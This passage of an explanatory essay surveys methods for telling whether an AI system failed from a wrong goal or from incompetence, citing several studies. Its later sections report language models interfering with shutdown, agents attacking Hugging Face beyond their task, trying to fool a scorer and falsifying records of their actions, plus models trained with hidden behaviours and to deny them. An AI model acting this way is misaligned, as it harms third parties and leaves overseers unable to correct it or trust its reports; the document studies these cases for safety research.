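| Optimal, goal of 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, goal of 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| 10% random actions | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 50% random actions | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 90% random actions | 0.008 | 0.091 |

(In the first row, the network's search failed to find a utility function as good as the true reward.)

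A larger goal is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the policy was aiming for it. The second column stays high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest part of the goal, so it looks like an agent whose goal is only those squares. When the goal has four squares, a policy that is optimal under the true reward scores almost twice as high for a narrower goal as for the true one.

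The policy with 10% random actions is more worrying for using MEG for diagnosis. It otherwise follows a policy for the true reward, yet its score for some other utility function is about eleven times its score for the true one. This is probably because a single random step beside the cliff greatly reduces the return, and MEG for a known reward depends only on the return. A researcher who took the highest-scoring utility function to be the agent's goal would mistake a slight loss of competence for a change of goal.

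The scores also depend on the distribution of situations. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two almost identical policies can score very differently if their first moves differ and lead them to spend their time in different parts of the environment. In the training levels of the hundred-level example, R, R′ and R″ all predict all three policies perfectly, so every MEG score is 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a true goal, unlike a spurious one, should keep predicting behaviour when someone changes the environment, but they leave this extension to future work.

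Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such number can be objective, because it measures how well a chosen formal model fits a system. One of their objections is that behavior may not settle how finely to describe a goal. The same play may fit both a tennis player who wants to win the match and one who wants to win it by a certain margin. This ambiguity often doesn't matter for diagnosing goal misgeneralization, just as the exact wording of the CoinRun agent's proxy goal didn't.

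Rajcic and Søgaard raise another objection that is harder to answer, which is that a measure should distinguish aiming at a goal from being able to reach it. In the hundred-level example, MEG for R is 0 both for an agent that seeks the coin but cannot recognise it in a new place and for an agent that doesn't care about coins. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) makes a similar criticism of behavioural measures in general, that consistent failure may reflect limited ability rather than the absence of a goal.

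One response is to measure the ability separately. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares an agent's performance with what it could have achieved by fully using its capabilities. An agent that measures blocks badly will not build the best tower, but it can still count as fully goal-directed if it does as well as its measurements allow. This works for tasks that divide into known skills that one can test separately.

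Researchers diagnosing a particular experiment often use a simpler check. To show that the low returns in their experiments came from a wrong goal and not from incapable agents, Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured each policy's return on levels where the intended and proxy goals agree, and its return under the proxy goal on the distinguishing levels. The policies performed capably on the levels where the goals agree. On the distinguishing levels, their return under the proxy goal tended to be high where their return under the intended goal was low, which suggests that they had kept enough skill to pursue the proxy.

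In the hundred-level example, with a reward of 10 for success, the proxy policy would score 10 on both parts of this check, and the broken policy would score 10 and then 0. The check needs no prior over goals, no tuning and no search for a utility function. It needs a named proxy, which is easy to supply when researchers designed the environment around one. An agent that skilfully climbed to the highest platform in every changed level would also score 10 and then 0, so the check would not distinguish it from the agent that never left the start.

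## Can lost performance be divided into a goal part and a competence part?

A check on proxy returns gives only a yes or a no, but a real system can have a wrong goal and also pursue it badly. The natural way to measure how much lost performance comes from each fault is to compare the system with a hypothetical policy that pursues the same goal perfectly.

Let V(π) be the return of a policy π on the target distribution, measured by the intended goal R, and let B be the best return any policy could get. Let π′ be a policy that pursues the proxy goal R′ perfectly. Then

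**regret of π = [B − V(π′)] + [V(π′) − V(π)]**

This follows from the definitions of return and regret that Abdel Sadek and colleagues use, because V(π′) cancels. The first bracket, which we can call the *goal part*, is the loss from pursuing the wrong goal perfectly. The second, the *competence part*, is the further loss from pursuing that goal badly.

### The split in the hundred-level example

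If success is worth 1, regret equals the error rate and the best return is 1. An agent that pursues the right-hand end perfectly reaches the coin only in the 40 familiar levels, so its return under R is 0.4.

| Policy | Regret by R | Goal part | Competence part | Shortfall by R′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| Proxy | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Broken | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

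The split attributes all of the broken policy's failure to a wrong goal, as it does for the proxy policy. It even gives the intended policy a goal part of 0.6, which a negative competence part cancels.

In the formula, the goal part does not depend on π, so it is the same for every policy we might test. The competence part is the regret minus that constant. Two policies with the same regret therefore have the same split, just as they have the same maximum entropy goal-directedness for R.

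Choosing another candidate goal does not help if we use it for both policies. If the candidate is R, the goal part is 0 and the competence part is 0.6 for both. We get the expected answer only by using R′ for the proxy policy and R for the broken one, which requires already knowing which policy has which failure.

The last column gives each policy's shortfall from the best possible return under R′. This shortfall separates the two, as scoring by R′ did before. But someone has to supply R′, and the shortfall is not a part of the regret under R. The intended policy, for example, has a shortfall of 0.6 under R′ but no regret under R.

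The goal part is still useful for judging how dangerous a proxy goal would be. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) proves that the regret from perfectly optimizing a proxy is at most the sum of two terms. The first is small if there is at least one good choice that the proxy does not badly underrate. The second is the largest amount by which the proxy overrates any choice, so a single large overestimate can cause high regret.

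In the hundred-level example, the policy that scores highest under R′ gets a score of 1, which equals the best true return, so the first term is 0. That policy's true return is only 0.4, so its score under R′ is 0.6 too high. The bound is therefore 0.6, which equals the goal part. The bound describes what would happen if a system pursued R′, but it doesn't show whether any particular system does.

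### Negative parts and ties

The label "competence part" is misleading for the second bracket because incompetence can reduce harm. In the earlier version of the example with a hazard at the right-hand end, a planner that pursues that end perfectly averages −0.2, so the goal part is 1.2. A planner with the same goal that stalls half the time averages −0.1, so its competence part is −0.1 and its total regret is 1.1. A developer who saw a negative competence part might conclude that the system was unusually skilled, when stalling had reduced the harm it did.

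The split can also depend on an arbitrary choice of policy, because several policies may be optimal for the same proxy goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues allow for this in their theory by calling a level *possibly* distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy does badly on the intended goal, even if others do well.

In one of their mazes, the intended goal rewards a mouse for reaching some cheese, and the proxy goal rewards it only the first time it reaches the top left corner. Nothing the mouse does after that affects its return under the proxy, so a mouse that pursues the proxy perfectly may either go on to the cheese or stay in the corner.

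Suppose, for illustration, that the cheese is 10 steps away directly and 30 steps away by way of the corner, and that each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.999. The best return is about 0.99. A mouse that visits the corner first and then gets the cheese receives about 0.97, and a mouse that stays in the corner receives 0. The goal part is therefore 0.02 or 0.99, depending on which we choose as π′. If we choose the one that goes on to the cheese, a mouse that stays in the corner has a competence part of 0.97, even though it pursued the proxy perfectly. We could agree always to use the pursuer that gets the lowest return under R, but we would learn nothing about the mouse from that convention.

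### Dividing error into bias and variance

A method that did not need a named proxy goal would avoid these difficulties. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, propose one for language models. They give a model the same task many times and examine whether it goes wrong in the same way each time. Their formula is a standard one in statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. Statisticians normally estimate both by training many models on different data. Hägele and colleagues instead use one trained model and vary the random sampling of its answers and, in some experiments, the worked examples in its prompt.

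They interpret bias as consistent pursuit of a wrong objective, and variance as a sign of behaviour that serves no stable goal. In their view, failures dominated by variance would resemble industrial accidents. They call the share of the error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes average out completely.

For example, a question might have four possible answers, of which A is correct. One version uses the Brier score, the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the correct answer. A model that puts all its probability on one wrong answer has an error of 2.

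| Answers over many attempts | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C and D equally often | 2 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| A and B equally often | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The models in the first two rows are always wrong and have the same average loss, but the split distinguishes them because it uses which wrong answer each gave, information that expected loss leaves out. Hägele and colleagues use a related formula based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence for their main results, and report that the different versions lead to similar conclusions.

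The method adds less information when each attempt is recorded only as a pass or a fail. The paper's programming experiments record which of a task's automatic tests the model's code passes. Suppose the code passes a certain test in a fraction p of attempts. The error is then 1 − p, bias² is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, so for a single test it equals p, the pass rate. Any model that never passes the test scores 0, whatever its code does instead. Over many tests, the measure is an average of pass rates that gives more weight to the tests the model fails more often. A high value shows that the model is failing tests that it passes on other attempts. This is useful to know, but it comes entirely from the average losses on individual tests.

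### What the experiments found

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They did the research in summer 2025, so these models are well behind current ones. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on advanced science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), 500 software problems from SWE-bench Verified, and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. The researchers collected at least 30 attempts at almost every task.

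Their most robust finding is that error-incoherence rises with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it takes. Since harder questions also lead to longer reasoning, they compared attempts at the same question, splitting them into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. Accuracy was similar in both groups, but the longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence. This makes difficulty a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out every other one. For example, longer reasoning may be able to plausibly reach more of the available answers, which would be a property of the questions as much as of the models.

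On easy MMLU questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy. Bias fell with size at a similar rate on easy and hard questions, but variance fell more slowly on the hard ones.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. This setting has a known goal and allows many steps. As network size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. They conclude that the networks learned the correct objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over a long sequence of steps.

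The distinction between bias and variance is of practical use however one interprets it, because averaging several independent answers reduces variance without changing bias. Using 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question, the researchers confirmed that variance fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number averaged. If bias² is 0.1 and variance is 0.3, for example, averaging eight answers would reduce the error from 0.4 to about 0.14. Averaging is less practical when an agent's actions cannot be undone.

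### A consistent failure may have no goal behind it

In the hundred-level example, neither the proxy policy nor the broken policy varies between attempts at the same changed level, so all the error of both is bias. Because the method reads bias as a wrong goal, it classifies the broken policy as consistently pursuing a wrong objective, even though that policy's errors come from image processing that fails consistently.

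Pooling the levels does not help. Suppose each changed level is 100 units long, with the coin equally likely to be anywhere along it, and let the error be the squared distance between the coin and where the character stops. The proxy policy stops on average 50 units too far right, and the broken policy 50 units too far left. In both cases bias² is 2,500, the variance is about 833 and the error-incoherence is 0.25. Squaring the bias removes its direction, which is the only difference between the two policies here.

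Similarly, in Hägele and colleagues' own experiment with small networks, the smaller ones could no longer follow the correct path after a certain number of steps and stagnated, which reduced their variance. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, objects that bias from lack of ability is different from bias that reflects what a system is inclined to do. It also points out that a broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as highly coherent.

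Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, accepted the point about the broken model. In the same discussion, a coauthor suggested that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they measured. *From Drift to Hot Mess Failures* similarly separates three properties: getting the same result across repeated attempts at a task, being consistent within one attempt, and maintaining a goal over time. Sohl-Dickstein and his coauthors measured the first, and goal misgeneralization concerns the last.

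The paper suggests dividing bias further, into the average difference between the model's behaviour and its training objective, and the difference between the training objective and what the designers intended. This division does not distinguish the proxy policy from the broken policy in CoinRun. The designers rewarded what they intended, so the second difference is 0 and the bias of both policies falls entirely under the first.

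David Johnston makes a better argument for treating variance as evidence in a comment on the critical post. Johnston reasons that a capable system with a wrong goal should usually fail consistently, because it can find the best way to achieve its goal and has no reason to choose at random. Johnston's example is the CoinRun agent. Mistakes from a lack of competence, on the other hand, may depend on accidents of wording or sampling, and need not be the same each time.

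An inconsistent failure is stronger evidence of incompetence than a consistent failure is of a wrong goal. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 90% of failures from wrong goals are consistent, as are 50% of failures from incompetence. A consistent failure then multiplies the odds of a wrong goal by only 1.8, while an inconsistent one multiplies the odds of incompetence by 5. A consistent failure would be much less informative if the network were deterministic, because it would always respond to the same input in the same way.

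Even the inference from inconsistency has exceptions. Another commenter noted that the best strategy in some games is random. A skilled poker player bluffs unpredictably, so the player's bets would show high variance without any lack of skill or purpose. Variance can also have several causes. *The Hot Mess Paper Conflates Three Distinct Failure Modes* suggests that a model may lose track of relevant information during a long task, fail to look for information it needs, or have badly calibrated values. It predicts that lost information accounts for most of the incoherence in long tasks, but nobody has yet run the test it proposes, which is to repeat the information just before the model decides.

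Part of the dispute was about how much the results imply about future systems. The critical post gives the example of a hypothetical model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its error is almost entirely variance, but the post disputes that this is a reason to expect the model not to pursue harmful goals coherently. Sohl-Dickstein replied that such a model would be safer than one with the opposite proportions, because its bad behaviour would be less consistent from one occasion to the next. In a summary revised after the criticism, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent. They also acknowledge that their method requires a well-defined target, which limits what it can show about hidden goals.

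### Comparing a system with its own abilities

The comparison with an imaginary policy can work if that policy has the system's abilities instead of its supposed goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* estimates how well a model could do at a task by testing it on the skills the task requires. Let A be this achievable return, V the return the model actually gets, and V₀ the return from choosing actions at random. The model's goal-directedness is

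GD = (V − V₀) / (A − V₀)

A score of 1 means the model made full use of its abilities, a score of 0 means it did no better than chance, and a negative score means it did worse than chance. A score above 1 would show that the researchers had underestimated its abilities.

The same quantities divide the regret in a new way:

regret = [B − A] + [A − V]

The first bracket is the loss from limited ability, and the second is the loss from ability the model had but did not use. Suppose the best possible tower of two blocks is 19 cm high, and a model has the skill to build one of 18 cm but builds one of 17 cm. Random choice would give 15 cm. The model loses 1 cm to each cause, and its goal-directedness is 2/3. A comes from separate tests of each system, so it differs between systems, unlike the goal part in the earlier identity.

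The paper uses a simulated world of blocks that models control with written commands. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm high, and a measurement of its height has a typical error of 10%. A model may measure as often as it likes, so it can get a good estimate by averaging. There are four main tasks:

- *Information gathering*: build the highest possible tower from two blocks, after measuring them.
- *Cognitive effort*: given the heights, divide all the blocks between two towers so that the lower one is as high as possible.
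- *Plan and execute*: work out the same division and then build it, with a 20% chance that an action goes wrong and a 20% chance of a distracting passage from Wikipedia.
- *Combined*: do all of this without knowing the heights in advance.

To find the achievable return for information gathering, the researchers asked each model only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made similar errors but always chose the two blocks it estimated to be tallest. They ran 10,000 simulations for each task and setting. The other tasks required further tests of whether a model could list possible arrangements, evaluate them, choose the best and build a specified one.

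The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times with three, four and five blocks. Most models did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to doing so, and their apparent shortfall on the tasks that required measuring was small enough that it could be due to chance.

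The most common fault was taking too few measurements. Every model measured each block significantly fewer times when it needed the height for a larger task than when its only task was to estimate the height. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then continued without doing so.

Goal-directedness did not depend on performance alone. No model did the planning and building task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had very high goal-directedness on it because they did about as well as their separate skills allowed. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement but did no better than the other models on the whole task, so their goal-directedness was lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something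 fairly stable about each model.

The length of the conversation did not fully explain the shortfall, although models often do worse when they have more text to process. When the researchers took the Gemini models through the separate skills one after another in a single conversation, the models generally did better than on the full task, with some exceptions. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results on information gathering, and telling it that its answer did not matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it fell well short of what its abilities allowed.

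### What unused ability leaves open

A model could score low because it is pursuing another goal or because it is careless. The paper measures directedness only towards the goal in the prompt, and it acknowledges that training may have given a model other goals, such as keeping its answers short or finishing quickly. A model that wanted to finish quickly would take few measurements, but a careless model with no competing goal might do the same.

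The estimate of ability also depends on assumptions. The researchers assume that a model will try harder on a short, separate test than on a long task, because the test demands less goal-directedness. If a model did not try on the separate tests either, they would underestimate its ability. They also assume that the model understands how to combine the skills, since otherwise poor planning would look like lack of effort. They examined the records and found that the models nearly always seemed to have the right idea, although the models needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. Dividing a task into different skills could also reveal unused ability that the original division missed.

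The method can still help settle which of the two descriptions of the proxy policy is right, which observing the original task could not do. Suppose the hundred-level agent could follow instructions. We could ask it to point to the coin on a new background, and then to travel to a marked place. If it can do both, its achievable return is 1, and the proxy policy's whole regret of 0.6 is unused ability. If it cannot find the coin in any changed level, its achievable return is 0.4, and the regret is all due to limited ability.

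We compare the methods on five possible systems. All of them succeed in the 40 familiar levels and never reach the coin in the other 60, so each has a regret of 0.6, measured by R. We assume that separate tests measure their abilities correctly. The variance column uses the Brier score, with the three possible destinations as answers.

| System in the changed levels | Shortfall by R′ | Share of error from variance | Unused ability |
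|---|---|---|---|
| Can find the coin, but seeks the right-hand end | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Seeks the coin, cannot find it, and goes right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cannot find the coin, and stalls | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Cannot find the coin, and either stalls or goes right at random | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Can find the coin, but prefers to stay at the start | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

The shortfall measured by R′ and the unused ability together identify the system that competently seeks the right-hand end, because only that system pursues R′ perfectly and could also have achieved R. This combination closely matches Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization. No single column identifies that system, and variance picks out only the system that behaves randomly.

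Each column requires information that the loss on the original levels does not provide. Measuring the shortfall by R′ requires a named proxy goal. Measuring variance requires repeated attempts and a record of what the system did when it failed. Measuring unused ability requires further tests and the assumption that the system tries to pass them. If the system in the first row could find the coin but did not try to point it out, its results would be identical to those in the second row.

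## Can interventions or a look inside the system settle which failure occurred?

Without relying on a system's cooperation, investigators can change its surroundings one feature at a time to see which feature its behaviour follows, or they can examine its internal states. Changing the surroundings only produces more behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem that behaviour fits many goals still applies. But a well-chosen change can greatly reduce what the investigator has to assume.

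### Changing one feature at a time

In the hundred-level example, the coin's position and the background change together. Suppose the designers instead build an equal number of levels for each combination of position and background.

| Levels | Loss of the proxy policy | Loss of the broken policy |
|---|---|---|
| Coin at the right-hand end, old background | 0 | 0 |
| Coin at the right-hand end, new background | 0 | 1 |
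| Coin elsewhere, old background | 1 | 0 |
| Coin elsewhere, new background | 1 | 1 |

The average loss still doesn't distinguish the two policies, because it is 0.5 for both. We can tell them apart from the individual rows, since the proxy policy fails whenever the coin moves and the broken policy fails whenever the background changes.

Langosco and colleagues used a similar idea in a maze game. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so its choice depended more on colour than on shape.

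A test like this covers only the features someone thought to vary. It also shows which change causes a failure, but not why. For example, an agent that seeks the coin but can recognise it only at the right-hand end would have the same losses as the proxy policy in all four rows.

### When parts of a system disagree

The CoinRun agent had two learned parts, an *actor* that chose actions and a *critic* that estimated how much reward was still to come. Training used the critic's estimates to improve the actor, but after training the critic had no effect on the agent's actions.

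Langosco and colleagues tested what the critic responded to by collecting its estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. The researchers also computed how strongly each part of an image affected the estimate, and found that the wall at the end of the level mattered at least as much as the coin.

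In the next test, the agent could pass through the wall at the end of the level. In a typical run, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, where the coin usually lay in training. If the actor had been pursuing what the critic rated highly, it would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. It reached the wall 114 times and went through every time.

The designers wanted the agent to reach the coin, the critic gave its highest estimates at the wall, and the actor kept moving right. "Move right" best describes the trained agent's behavior, because the actor alone controls it. But if engineers replaced the actor with a program that searched for the situations the critic rates highest, the new agent would presumably stop at the wall. The system's goal therefore depends on which parts are in control. Langosco and colleagues point out that a mismatch between actor and critic could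 cause goal misgeneralization even if the critic had learned the correct values. An inspector who checked only the critic would then find nothing wrong.

The critic's estimates can also be interpreted in two ways. A high estimate at a wall with no coin may look like a preference for walls. It could equally be called a mistaken prediction, because the critic is trained to predict reward, and in training there was always a reward beside the wall.

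### Would the system act differently if its actions had different effects?

Changing what a system's actions achieve is a more demanding test than changing what it encounters, for example by moving a wall. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

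In the main example, a mouse chooses between two squares on slippery ice. It moves in the direction it chooses with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it chooses left, the probability is 0.3. If an experimenter changes the cheese's probability of being on the right to 0.1, these two probabilities swap, and a mouse that knows about the change and wants cheese will start to choose left.

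Further experiments can separate what the mouse wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means to something else. If the experimenter makes the ice more slippery, the mouse may change its choice. If the experimenter also makes the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets the cheese, a mouse that cares only about cheese will stop responding to the ice, because its position mattered only as a way to get cheese.

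The same reasoning could show whether an agent values the right-hand end of a level or only the coin it expects there, provided the agent knows that the coin's placement has changed. Kenton and colleagues distinguish interventions made before a system settles on its policy, which it can adapt to, from interventions made afterwards, which it cannot. The CoinRun test moved the coins afterwards, so the agent had no chance to learn that they could be anywhere.

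Most policies do not adapt after training. Kenton and colleagues compare them to a thermostat, which will behave the same way if someone replaces the heater with a cooler. Its designer would have built it differently for a cooler, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Similarly, the process of training a policy counts as an agent, but the finished policy generally does not.

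When Langosco and colleagues moved some of the coins during CoinRun training, the resulting agents went for the coin. The causal test therefore finds an agent in the training process, and its goal is the coin, as the designers intended. But the test finds no agent in the finished policy, which runs past the coin, so it attributes no goal to the policy, intended or unintended.

The test also assumes competence, because the proof that it identifies the right decisions and goals requires every agent to choose optimally in every situation the experimenter creates. A mouse that wants cheese but cannot work out where it has gone will not adapt, so the test would wrongly indicate that the mouse does not want the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues add that the test gives only a yes-or-no answer, and that someone has to label by hand which variables describe events and which describe the rules behind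 them.

Language models can often adapt to a change without retraining, because an experimenter can describe the change to them. This makes the causal test more practical for them than for the CoinRun agent.

### Reading a system's beliefs

An agent that acts sensibly on false beliefs can look aimless, but its internal states may show what it believed. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes an attempt to recover beliefs this way from GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. The model received a grid as text and had to reach a goal square, choosing one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open floors to mazes. The researchers generated ten grids for each combination of size and wall density, and ran the model ten times on each grid.

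The researchers first tested the model's behaviour and found that about 97% of its moves were optimal on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. Rotating a grid, reflecting it or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference, but adding a key with no door to open did. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. The researchers suspect that the instructions conflicted with an association learned in training, since keys usually mean progress in games. On this evidence, the model may have pursued the key for its own sake or as a mistaken means of reaching the goal.

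The researchers then trained *probes*, small classifiers that take a network's internal states as input, to predict whether each square contained the model, the goal, a wall or open floor. The better type of probe was correct about 70% of the time. Its top predictions for the positions of the model and the goal were off by less than two squares on average.

The researchers treated the decoded grid as the model's belief and worked out the best moves on it. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one. They conclude that a substantial share of the failures came from inaccurate beliefs rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

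Some of these matches must be luck. On an open floor, two of the four possible moves usually lead towards the goal, so about half of the mistaken moves would be correct on a random map. In a maze without loops, only one move is right, so roughly a quarter would be. (These are rough estimates, not figures from the paper.) On the decoded grids, 88% of the mistaken moves were correct for the most open grids where the model made any mistakes, and 37% were correct for the mazes. The evidence is therefore fairly strong for the open grids but weak for the mazes, where the model made most of its mistakes.

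Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves. Using internal states from before the model began to reason, it got all of the first five moves right in 7.3% of runs, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. Those states evidently contained some information about the route.

A probe can find information that the model does not use, so the researchers replaced some of the model's internal states with states from a run in which the goal or the model's position was different. If the model relied on those states, its moves should have changed. Replacing them in a single layer, at positions like those the probes had read, had no effect. The moves changed only when they replaced the states in every layer at once, either where the model reads the grid or just before it gives its move. The paper therefore leaves open whether the decoded beliefs caused the moves.

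Trinh and colleagues suspect that the CoinRun agent does not represent the coin at all, and a probe could test this. Locating the coin with a probe would not show that the agent uses that information, and a failure to locate it might mean only that the probe was too simple. In the grid study, a linear probe was right only 39% of the time on 11 × 11 grids, while a more flexible probe was right 76% of the time.

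Even perfect knowledge of a system's beliefs would not reveal its goals. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that reverse-engineering a network's algorithm might reveal which variables it is trying to control, but in 2024 they considered this research to be at an early stage.

### Auditing models with known faults

The researchers in the grid study knew what to look for. In an *audit*, investigators look for unwanted behaviour without knowing what it is. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how often audits succeed on models whose faults they had planted. They trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, being secretly loyal to a country or inventing citations. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours.

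The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It audited each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an audit counted as a success if any of its ten final guesses was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The most effective additional tool raised this to 58% by having a helper model write many varied texts for the target model to continue outside the usual chat format.

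Tools that used the target's internal states did less well. On one group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference on models that had learned from examples of the behaviour. One tool altered the target's internal states to try to make it more honest, and success fell to 22.3%.

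Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce useful evidence without helping the investigator. Sometimes the investigator hardly used the tool. At other times, it could not tell the useful evidence from noise or did not turn that evidence into a hypothesis. A stronger investigator might do better with the same tools. Planted behaviour may also leave different traces from a goal that emerges unintentionally in training.

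Another difficulty is that an audit succeeds if it identifies the behaviour, even if it does not show whether the model's goals or a lack of competence caused it. For example, an investigator who correctly reports that a model invents citations has not established whether the model is trying to mislead people or cannot tell real references from plausible ones.

### Was it a goal or confusion?

Investigators of actual misbehaviour have to determine which failure occurred. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a bad action is not enough to conclude that a model is misaligned, because the model may have had benign reasons. The post calls the necessary follow-up *model forensics* and reports that researchers who have looked closely at worrying behaviour have mostly found benign explanations.

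Resistance to shutdown is a well-studied example. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen language models. Several, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. The behaviour might reflect a desire to survive, a strong drive to finish tasks or uncertainty about which instruction mattered more.

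Interpretability researchers tried to separate these explanations by changing the instructions for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model was working through mathematics problems when a message warned it that requesting the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted anything except an immediate request as non-compliance. With no advance instruction about shutdown, the model complied in 7% of 1,000 runs. Compliance rose to 84% when they told it beforehand to allow a shutdown, and to 100% when they said that this instruction took priority over the problems.

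The researchers tested the survival explanation with two further changes. First, they kept the clear instruction but told the model that the shutdown would also wipe it and replace it with a newer model. It still complied in all 1,000 runs. They then went back to the original instructions but sent the shutdown request only after the model had submitted its answers, and it again complied every time. A model with a strong desire to survive should have resisted in at least some of these runs, though a weak preference could have gone unnoticed.

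The researchers concluded that ambiguous instructions were the simplest explanation. The model's written reasoning supported this, since it wrote about needing to finish the problems or save its progress in the runs where it did not comply. But other researchers thought the model understood that a shutdown would stop it from finishing and resisted for that reason, unless a clear instruction outweighed the task. Both accounts predict full compliance once the instruction is clear. They differ about cases that no instruction covers, where a model that reasons in the second way could take other unwanted actions that help with its task. Other wordings of the clarified instruction also reduced the resistance without eliminating it.

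Asking a model to explain itself afterwards is less reliable than reading what it wrote at the time. In a discussion of *Why did my model do that*, one of the post's authors imagined showing OpenAI's o3 a different model's transcript and telling o3 it was its own. o3 might then produce a lot of deceptive reasoning unrelated to its own behaviour. The author thought everything they knew about o3's behaviour in their test was consistent with confusion about the user's wishes, but considered that explanation far from proved.

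### The motive for the Hugging Face attack

A much larger case followed in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The test required each agent to break into a program using one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI first reported that the agents wanted to steal solutions to the test.

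A closer investigation pointed to a different motive. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files they had exchanged. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. They had already found a way to work out the data they were supposed to retrieve, so stolen answers would have added little. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the data. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete in the permitted way, so they were looking for a way to fool that check.

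The check that the agents believed in did not exist. As far as METR could tell, they could have received full marks by submitting what they already had. Their behaviour makes sense only given this false belief, which a record of their scores would not have revealed.

Confusion about what was allowed doesn't explain the agents' behavior well, because they wrote that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway. Passing the test was probably not their only motive. They also generally tended to help one another, and an OpenAI researcher noted that some of their training had rewarded or encouraged collaboration with other agents.

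One agent's behavior came close to a natural version of the causal test. It had coordinated much of the earlier work on fooling the scorer, and it hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the programs in the test. When the agents it sent to look found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. An agent that wanted access only to get a better score would behave this way. But its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time.

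Reading motives from written reasoning assumes that the reasoning reflects what drives the behaviour. One finding supports this assumption here. Many agents were inclined to falsify the record of their actions but did not seem inclined to disguise their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read it. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified actions, and all the cases METR found were small and obvious tests.

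The volume of material was a greater problem, because METR's investigators had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. The model made errors that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately.

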